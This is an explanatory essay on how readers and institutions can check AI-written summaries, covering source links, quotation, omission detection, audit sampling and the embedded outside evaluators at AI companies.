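| Design | What the reader sees | What it can expose | What it can't expose |
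|---|---|---|---|
| Links to exact passages | Clicking on a sentence opens the passage behind it. | Fabrication, and distortion if she reads the passage | Omission of a fact from elsewhere in the record |
| Quotation before paraphrase | The source's own words come first, then the summary. | Distortion | A quotation that has lost its context |
| Marks for doubt and disagreement | Labels say "estimate" or "the auditor disagrees". | Overstated certainty | Mistakes in statements that carry no mark |
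| Reader's view first | She writes down her own answer or questions before the summary appears. | Conflicts with her own answer, and gaps she thought to ask about | Anything she has no view on and doesn't think to ask |
| List of omitted items | A short list follows the summary. | Omission | Facts missing from the list as well |

### From a sentence to its source

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested the first design on medical records. When a clinician clicks a sentence in the summary, the software opens the original note, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. The software matches each summary sentence to the most similar source sentence, using the same technique as retrieval software. It classes the summary sentence as verified if the similarity score is at least 0.70.

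The 46 clinicians who tried the software gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. But they used two invented patient charts, and the study, which came partly from a company called Abstractive Health, didn't test whether they caught errors. A high similarity score is also weak evidence that a statement is true. "She is allergic to penicillin" and "she is not allergic to penicillin" have almost the same words, so the pair could easily score above 0.70. The link would still take clinicians to the right line, where they could see the mistake.

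Links let readers catch fabrications because every link starts from a statement in the summary. If the model invented the statement, the reader finds either no passage or one that doesn't support it. An omitted fact, such as the asylum claimant's 2023 arrest, has no link, so the reader would see it only if it was next to a passage they opened.

### How often citations support the claim

Links help readers only if the linked sources support the claims. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early test of AI search engines, people judged that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied, with a range of 63.6% to 89.5% across engines. Citations fully supported only 58.7% of statements from Bing Chat and 67.6% from NeevaAI, two of the engines tested.

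In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 more recent models that search the web and write long reports. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A reader who only glances at a linked page would therefore usually be reassured, often wrongly.

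The models' citations got worse when they were allowed to do more research. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4.

These results don't show that citations have got worse since 2023. The earlier study used human judges, while Onweller and colleagues used a language model and checked only 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. They also applied each citation to any uncited sentences before it, so some failures may come from matching a citation to sentences it wasn't intended to support. Newer models may do better than those tested.

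The number of citations is a poor guide to accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate (84.7%) but answered 93.7% of questions correctly, while GPT-5 had a higher rate (97.8%) and answered 85.0% correctly. Six models are too few to rule out a connection, but a director shouldn't trust a report more because it has more citations.

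### How often readers open the links

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page included Google's AI-written summary, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When the page had no AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

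The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because the study counted only the first three sources in each summary. It also collected the summaries in April, so some people may have seen different ones in March. Most searches also matter much less than a board decision.

People with more reason to check still opened few links. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with ChatGPT, which had the highest rates, the students clicked on about 12% of references and hovered over about 22%. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) shows that users clicked links in at least 15% of one tool's reports. For another tool, the click rate was 5.5% on reports that a model rated as high quality and 3.8% on those it rated as low quality.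 These users were probably looking for further reading, because if they had clicked mainly to catch errors, the worse reports should have had more clicks.

Opening every link would also take too long. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected Google's AI summaries for 3,481 medical questions. The summaries averaged 283 words. Those with sources cited 8.5 on average, and another 327 cited none. Opening every source would mean reading several web pages to check one short summary.

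A board has an advantage in checking sources because several people read the same paper. If each of ten directors independently opens 5% of the links, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them opens any given link. In practice they would probably pick many of the same links, which lowers that chance.

### Making the check cheaper than the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied when people make the effort to check an AI's answer. Across five experiments, 731 participants had to find the true exit of a maze from four options. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

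Seeing the route made people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion in the largest maze, which had 50 squares on each side, but made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes. Tracing a line through a large maze is much quicker than solving it, while a small maze is easy to solve anyway. Written directions ("left, up, right…") didn't help, because following them took too much effort. When the software coloured the illegal part of the route blue, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

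The same reasoning applies to a link. Let *e* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the time that catching it would save, and *t* the time the check takes. Checking is worthwhile if

e × d × L > t

Suppose, for illustration, that *e* is 5%, *d* is 80% and an undetected error would lose the director an hour. The check is then worth at most 2.4 minutes of her time. She should open a link to the exact passage, which might take 30 seconds to check, but she is right to skip a link to the front page of a 40-page report, which might take ten minutes. The summaries in the Home Office's asylum pilot had no page references, so they were even harder to check.

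Mazes are unusually easy to check, because anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong. Deciding whether a paragraph supports a claim takes judgement, so even a precise link to the source may not make checking as easy as it was in the experiment.

### Can unopened links do harm?

Some readers may take a row of links as a sign that somebody has checked the text. If so, links could make a wrong summary more persuasive to the many people who never open them.

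There is some indirect evidence that references reassure readers even when they don't check them. Students in Ouyang and Narechania's study mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, although they rarely checked anything and some of the chatbots had poor references. But all nine chatbots showed references, so the students might have been just as satisfied without them. One clinician told Parambath and colleagues that clicking through to the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary", but being able to check the source is a good reason for trust.

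The maze experiments are some evidence against this worry. People who saw the tedious written directions accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that hard-to-use explanations don't increase trust. But they had deliberately removed features that might raise trust, and they cite earlier experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

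The harm is therefore plausible but unproven. It is most likely with links to long documents, which look as reassuring as links to exact passages but are much less likely to be worth opening.

### Quotation before paraphrase

A system can also copy the relevant passages first and then write its summary from them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured errors at each stage of three systems that write long reports from web searches. Each system divides the work among several AI agents, which pass text to one another. The table shows the share of sampled items with a mistake.

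| What the agent produced | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages copied word for word | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not measured |
| Summaries of one document | Not measured | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of all documents from one search | 62.0% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Research notes based on the earlier material | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |

A copied passage counted as a mistake if it had lost necessary context. For the other texts, missing or incomplete citations also counted, so the figures in the lower rows don't mean that half or more of the statements were false. The systems also gave different jobs to different models. Still, MS-Agent made fewer mistakes when summarising one document than when copying passages, so paraphrasing was not always the problem. Most problems began when the agents combined several documents.

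Hirsch and colleagues then gave the final writer the copied passages instead of the research notes and told it to avoid information without a citation. Together, these changes raised the share of claims with supporting citations by a modest 5 percentage points. A language model judged whether the citations supported the claims, and its judgments had matched those of human reviewers on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

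A quotation can mislead if it stops too early. Quoting only "They look like isolated cases" from the bank team's note would be accurate, but it would mislead the board because it omits the warning about the three branches in the same sentence. Requiring quotations to run to the end of the sentence would prevent this, though they would take up more space.

### Marks for doubt and disagreement

The simplest way to mark a claim is to include any doubt expressed in the source. The board paper could read "isolated cases (the team's impression, from three branches)", and if the branch managers disagreed, it could give their view beside the team's. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses, recommends that summaries separate documented facts from AI-generated interpretations. This would help a director see which statements came from the people who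 did the work, if the system labels them correctly.

Software can also display the model's confidence, but this is less useful if its confidence is just as high when it is wrong, as the Department for Transport found with its labelling tool.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested the effect of telling people when an AI is unsure. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recommended a replacement and explained it, but on a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some participants also saw a message such as "The AI is 60% confident" when the AI was unsure. Their results didn't differ significantly from those of participants who saw the recommendation and explanation without such a message.

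### Asking for the reader's view first

The same experiment also tested three ways of making people think before they relied on the AI. One group had to answer first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. Another had to click a button to see it, and a third had to wait 30 seconds. The table combines the three groups and shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

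| | No AI | AI shown at once | AI shown after answering, clicking or waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Does not apply | 64% | 48% |

The extra step more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Accuracy across all questions barely changed, and the figures imply that it fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. With a more reliable system, people might lose more by rejecting good advice than they gain by rejecting bad advice.

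The three groups didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do worst with the designs they liked and trusted most. A company that chooses software by asking directors which version they prefer could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

A director usually doesn't have enough facts to decide before she reads the board paper. But she can write down her questions beforehand, such as "How many branches did the team check?" If the summary doesn't answer one of them, she has found an omission without help from the AI. *To Trust or to Think* didn't test this version, which works only for questions she thinks of.

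### Software that looks for omissions

The usual way to check a summary for a specified fact is to compare the two and estimate whether the summary implies the fact. Karkehabadi and colleagues' four-step method, COVERAGE-TRACE, instead changes the source and leaves the summary alone.

1. Pick a fact in the source, for example that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well.
2. Make altered copies of the source with "two thirds", "one half" or "one third" in its place.
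3. Have a language model compute the probability of the same summary, word by word, first from the original source and then from each altered copy.
4. Compare the results. If the summary includes the fact, it should be less probable when the source contradicts it. If the summary leaves the fact out, changing the fact should make little difference.

If ℓ(S | X) is the average log-probability per word (strictly, per token) of summary *S* given source *X*, the score is

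Dependence = ℓ(S | original source) − average of ℓ(S | altered source)

A low score suggests an omission. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of meeting transcript summaries, each consisting of a summary with the chosen fact and a copy without it. They measured the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen summary with the omission as more suspicious than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probability was between 0.764 and 0.825 across four language models, compared with 0.640 for the best of the other methods they tried.

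The result depends heavily on wording, because replacing a word in the source with a synonym can also change the summary's probability. When the researchers subtracted this effect, the scores fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. This is a serious weakness for AI-written accounts, which mostly paraphrase. A simpler version of the method also scored lower on qualifications (0.766) than on quantities (0.888), though each group had fewer than 25 examples. The lower score matters because repeated summarising tends to lose qualifications first.

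Karkehabadi and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate, which would depend on the score below which the software raises an alarm. A rough estimate is possible if the scores for covered and omitted facts follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose a source contains 100 key facts and the summary omits ten. With the best result, 0.825, software set to catch eight of the omissions would also flag about 28 facts that the summary does include. With a result of 0.61, catching eight would mean wrongly flagging about 60. A director wouldn't read such a list for long, so somebody would have to check it before it reached her.

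### One paragraph in three versions

These designs change what a director can notice in the bank's board paper, for example. The team wrote in its note, "We found 14 suspect accounts. They look like isolated cases, but we could check only three branches, and one manager would not release her files." Suppose an AI system turns this into two sentences for the board and adds a detail that is not in the note.

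| Version | What the director sees |
|---|---|
| Plain | "A review found 14 suspect accounts. These are isolated cases, and the branches have retrained their staff." |
| With links | The same paragraph. "14 suspect accounts" and "isolated cases" link to the matching sentences in the note. The words about retraining have no link. |
| With links and omitted items | The same paragraph and links, followed by: "Not included above: the team could check only three branches. One manager would not release her files." |

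The plain version gives her no reason to question anything. With links, she can see without clicking that the statement about retraining has no source, which exposes the fabrication. This works only if the software leaves unsupported statements unlinked instead of linking them to the closest passage it can find. She has to open the link for "isolated cases" to find that "look like" has become "are" and that the team checked only three branches. The link would show her much less if the team had described those limits on another page.

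In the third version, she learns about the three branches and the missing files without clicking anything. She can then ask why the manager kept her files, which is probably the most useful question to ask about this review.

The list is useful only if it includes the right facts. If the model that wrote the paragraph also writes the list, it may rate the manager's refusal as unimportant both times. A longer note would also contain hundreds of omitted facts, most of which wouldn't matter.

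The bank could reduce both problems by deciding in advance what every review must report, such as the number of branches checked and any files the team could not see. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a medical system built this way. Its designers listed what a heart-failure patient's summary should contain. The model looks for each item in the patient's record and links key details to their source. In a pilot, doctors who relied on the summaries often reviewed records faster without becoming less accurate. The bank's software could similarly print "not stated" beside any listed item it didn't find, so a director would see the gap even if nobody had noticed it before.

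## How can an institution check AI-written reports?

Software that prints "not stated" beside a missing item helps a director only if it fills in the other items correctly, and to find that out somebody has to open the records. An organisation can arrange this through five checks:

- comparing a random sample of reports with their source records
- giving readers a right to see those records
- letting readers talk to the people who did the work
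- commissioning a second briefing written without the same model
- disclosing the use of AI and naming a person who answers for the text

Each one costs time or money, and each can turn into paperwork that nobody learns from.

### How many summaries to check

In the Home Office's dip sample of asylum summaries, 45 of 203 (22%) failed their first review. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 17% to 28%, using the standard Wilson formula. Another 19 summaries have no explained result. If all of them failed, the rate in the sample would be 32%.

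Even if none of the 203 summaries had failed, the true failure rate could still have been about 1.5%, because at that rate a random sample of 203 has a 5% chance of containing no faulty summaries. At the same rate, 750 of 50,000 summaries would be faulty.

Finding rare errors requires much larger samples. If a share *p* of summaries contains a certain error, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random checks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

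| How often the error occurs | Checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 summaries | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

A report that contains invented references usually has enough of them for a checker to find one quickly. iAfrica reports that 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong in a threat report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and that at least six of the 67 sources in South Africa's withdrawn AI policy did not exist. Looking up a random sample of 53 ENISA footnotes would have given a 95% chance of finding at least one bad reference. For the South African policy, the same chance would have required a random sample of 26 sources, which an official could look up in a morning.

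These figures depend on the checkers recognising every error. An organisation can test this by secretly adding summaries with known faults to the sample. If the checkers find 12 of 20 planted faults, they probably find about 60% of the real ones, so a measured failure rate of 9% would suggest a true rate of about 15%. Whoever plants the faults must remove those summaries before a decision-maker sees them.

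### Why the author shouldn't choose the sample

Suppose a unit writes 1,000 summaries in a month, 900 of short interviews and 100 of long ones. If 5% of the short-interview summaries and 40% of the long-interview summaries are faulty, the overall rate is 8.5%. The unit's manager gives the checker 200 summaries of short interviews because they are quicker to review. The checker finds about ten faulty summaries and correctly reports a rate of 5% for the ones she received. Checking more summaries of short interviews would make that 5% estimate more precise, but it would not reveal the overall rate.

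Somebody outside the unit should therefore use random numbers to pick which summaries to check from the complete list. They should pick only after the summaries are finished, because a unit that knows which ones will be checked can take more care over those. If summaries of long interviews are a particular worry, the checker can draw a separate random sample of them.

Even a random sample can become a formality. A checker will find few omissions unless she lists the key facts in the record before she reads the summary. The marking form can also be too lenient about omissions, as the Home Office's is. The organisation may also file the results without acting on them, which it could prevent by deciding beforehand what failure rate would make it suspend the tool or check everything. Some tools' output is not sampled at all. Open Rights Group found no quality control for the text generated by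 Asylum Policy Search, the Home Office's other tool.

### Records, people and a second briefing

The other checks depend on a right to see the raw records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law already gives company directors this right by letting them inspect the company's books for purposes related to their role. The company has to keep the records, protect confidential details and provide someone who can find things in them. The right loses its value if nobody uses it, or if the company answers a request with 70,000 unsorted messages or another AI summary. A board could use the right regularly by choosing one statement from each pack of papers and asking at the meeting for the original document behind it.

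Talking directly to the people who did the work takes time and can annoy their managers. It becomes a formality when management picks the staff, rehearses their answers and sits in the room. The director should choose whom to meet, preferably from a full list of the team.

In asylum cases, sending the claimant her summary would cost the Home Office very little, and she could spot within minutes that it left out an arrest. The legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned also argues that not letting applicants correct inaccurate summaries may breach data-protection law. Some claimants would need a translation, and a few might try to improve their testimony, but caseworkers could check any correction against the recording.

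A second briefing costs about as much as the first, so it makes sense only for the most important decisions. Its author should work from the source records, without seeing the first briefing or using a similar AI model. The check fails if she reads the first briefing to save time or uses the same AI system on a private account. It also fails if an official merges the two briefings before the meeting instead of showing the director both, because their disagreements are the most useful part.

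### A name at the bottom of the page

Disclosure takes the least work of the five checks and is probably the easiest to turn into a formality. If a company prints "AI may have been used in preparing this document" on every paper, directors have no reason to check one paper more than another. A useful statement would name the model, identify the parts it wrote and list what a person compared with the records.

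The person who signs needs time to make that comparison. At the asylum pilot's rate of 72 minutes per transcript, an official who signed 200 summaries a month would need 240 hours a month to review the transcripts, more than a full-time job allows. Her signatures would show only that she had approved the summaries, not that she had checked each one against its transcript.

Boards show a similar gap between having an AI policy and enforcing it. OnBoard found that 38% of respondents' boards had no AI policy, 12% had a formal policy shared with directors, and 6% had one that they enforced with signatures and reviews. Among respondents whose boards had a shared formal policy, 79% said their board had become more effective, compared with 81% of those whose boards had only basic guidelines, so making the policy formal had no visible benefit. The figure was 88% for boards that enforced their policy,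 but that group had only 32 respondents. Respondents were also judging their own boards, and OnBoard acknowledges that boards with enforced policies tend to be larger or better resourced.

An enforced policy doesn't necessarily make directors rely less on AI either. In the same survey, 80% of directors on boards with enforced policies used AI to summarise board papers, compared with 50% on boards with no policy. A policy about approved software may protect confidential papers without ensuring that directors read them.

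### When checking costs more than it saves

The obvious objection is that checking can use up the time AI saves. If a summary saves *s* minutes, a check takes *k* minutes, and staff check a share *f* of the summaries, then

Net saving per summary = s − f × k

The saving disappears when *f* equals *s* ÷ *k*. In the asylum pilot, the tool saved 23 minutes. If a proper check means spending 72 minutes reviewing the whole transcript, the break-even share is 23 ÷ 72, or 32%.

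| Share of summaries checked | Minutes saved per summary after checking |
|---|---|
| None | 23 |
| 10% | 15.8 |
| 32% | About 0 |
| All | −49 |

The objection therefore applies to checking everything, but mostly not to checking a sample. Looking for an error that occurs once in 200 summaries would require 598 checks, which would take about 720 hours. If the Home Office used the tool in each of the roughly 17,500 cases it handles in a month, the tool would save about 6,700 hours in that month alone, and checking the sample would take about a tenth of the time saved.

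A small organisation is at a disadvantage because it needs almost as many checks as a large one, even though it produces fewer reports. A board that receives ten papers a month would take five years to collect 600 papers. It would do better to check the two or three statements in each paper that could change its decision, or to ask the software's supplier for test results from many customers and have an outsider repeat some of the tests.

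Staff hours saved are also an incomplete measure, because undetected errors take up time too. Suppose 9% of summaries are faulty, as in the pilot, and a check catches 80% of the faults. Checking every summary would then catch a fault in 7.2% of them. The checks would save at least as much working time as they take if each fault caught saved at least 17 hours (72 minutes ÷ 0.072). Most faults probably waste much less time than that, because the caseworker may notice them or the decision may not depend on them. But a fault that leads to a wrongful refusal can cause two appeals, and the Home Office's hours don't measure the danger to a woman who is sent back.

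### What the rules required in late 2026

Few rules deal with AI-written reports directly. The closest is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and override them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when a system provides information for human decisions.

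Article 14 isn't in force for these systems yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act lists helping officials examine asylum claims as a high-risk use, but it exempts some systems that only do preparatory work. A supplier could argue that summarising an interview is preparatory, although a summary that omits an arrest can affect the decision. The Act doesn't list summarising board papers as a high-risk use, and it doesn't apply to the British Home Office.

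Under the UK government's AI Playbook, departments should keep meaningful human control over AI at the right stages. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office had made no effort to bring its asylum tools into line with the Playbook, even after admitting that the tools didn't comply. The Home Office had also not listed them in the government's public register of algorithms. The Playbook is guidance, not legislation, but according to the group's legal opinion, ignoring it is likely to be unlawful.

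Canada's government took a narrower approach after Deloitte included false citations in a 526-page health report for Newfoundland and Labrador. According to iAfrica, bidders for government contracts must now disclose "all intended uses of AI and/or machine learning". The government can also assess the risks before or after it awards a contract. Bidders disclose their plans before they start the work, so the disclosure can't show which paragraphs a model eventually wrote. Officials could fill that gap by assessing the risks afterwards.

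Bank supervisors have asked for a stronger check, but only on numbers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* in 2013. Under these principles, banks should be able to reconcile the figures in their risk reports with the systems the data came from. Ten years later, the committee judged only two of 31 large global banks fully compliant. A written conclusion such as "no systemic problem" is even harder to trace, because there is no ledger to reconcile it with.

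The Australian Institute of Company Directors published *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* in 2024. It starts with who in the company is accountable for AI. The guide is mainly about how companies use AI in their business, so a director who wants to know how far she may rely on an AI summary of her board papers will need further advice.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have promised a more ambitious check. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues for slowing down improvements in AI. Amodei heads Anthropic, whose reports on its models are hundreds of pages long, but he concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) quotes this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

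Anthropic's chief executive proposed *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* says the team would have ongoing, "employee-like" access to verify safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

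Anthropic began giving METR this access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The terms in the table come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI followed in November with four evaluators. Two of them published detailed terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

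| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but can't veto findings on risks, incidents and practices. |
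| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people have four months with selected models, training data and monitoring systems. | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff have six weeks, from early December, with a handful of models and selected internal tests. | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. |

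Anthropic has given one evaluator most of what it promised, but its other partners have less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first evaluator Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have such ties.

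OpenAI has not yet delivered employee-like access. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, but OpenAI accepts that this is less than METR had proposed, in a footnote noted by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

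The limits on contact with staff matter most. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI's advance approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way, so readers still depend partly on the company's word. But Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know that something is missing.

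OpenAI responds that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. The point about standards is fair, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) makes it too. Transluce also expects broader access in early 2027, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything OpenAI redacts from the public version.

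Even with full access, the evaluators would have more material than they could read. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Sampling calculations partly support this. If each of the six read 20 short transcripts a day, they would read 600 in a working week. A random sample of that size would have a 95% chance of including a problem that occurs once in 200 transcripts, but a 0.06% chance of including one that occurs once in a million. To find a problem that rare, they would depend on an employee telling them where to look.
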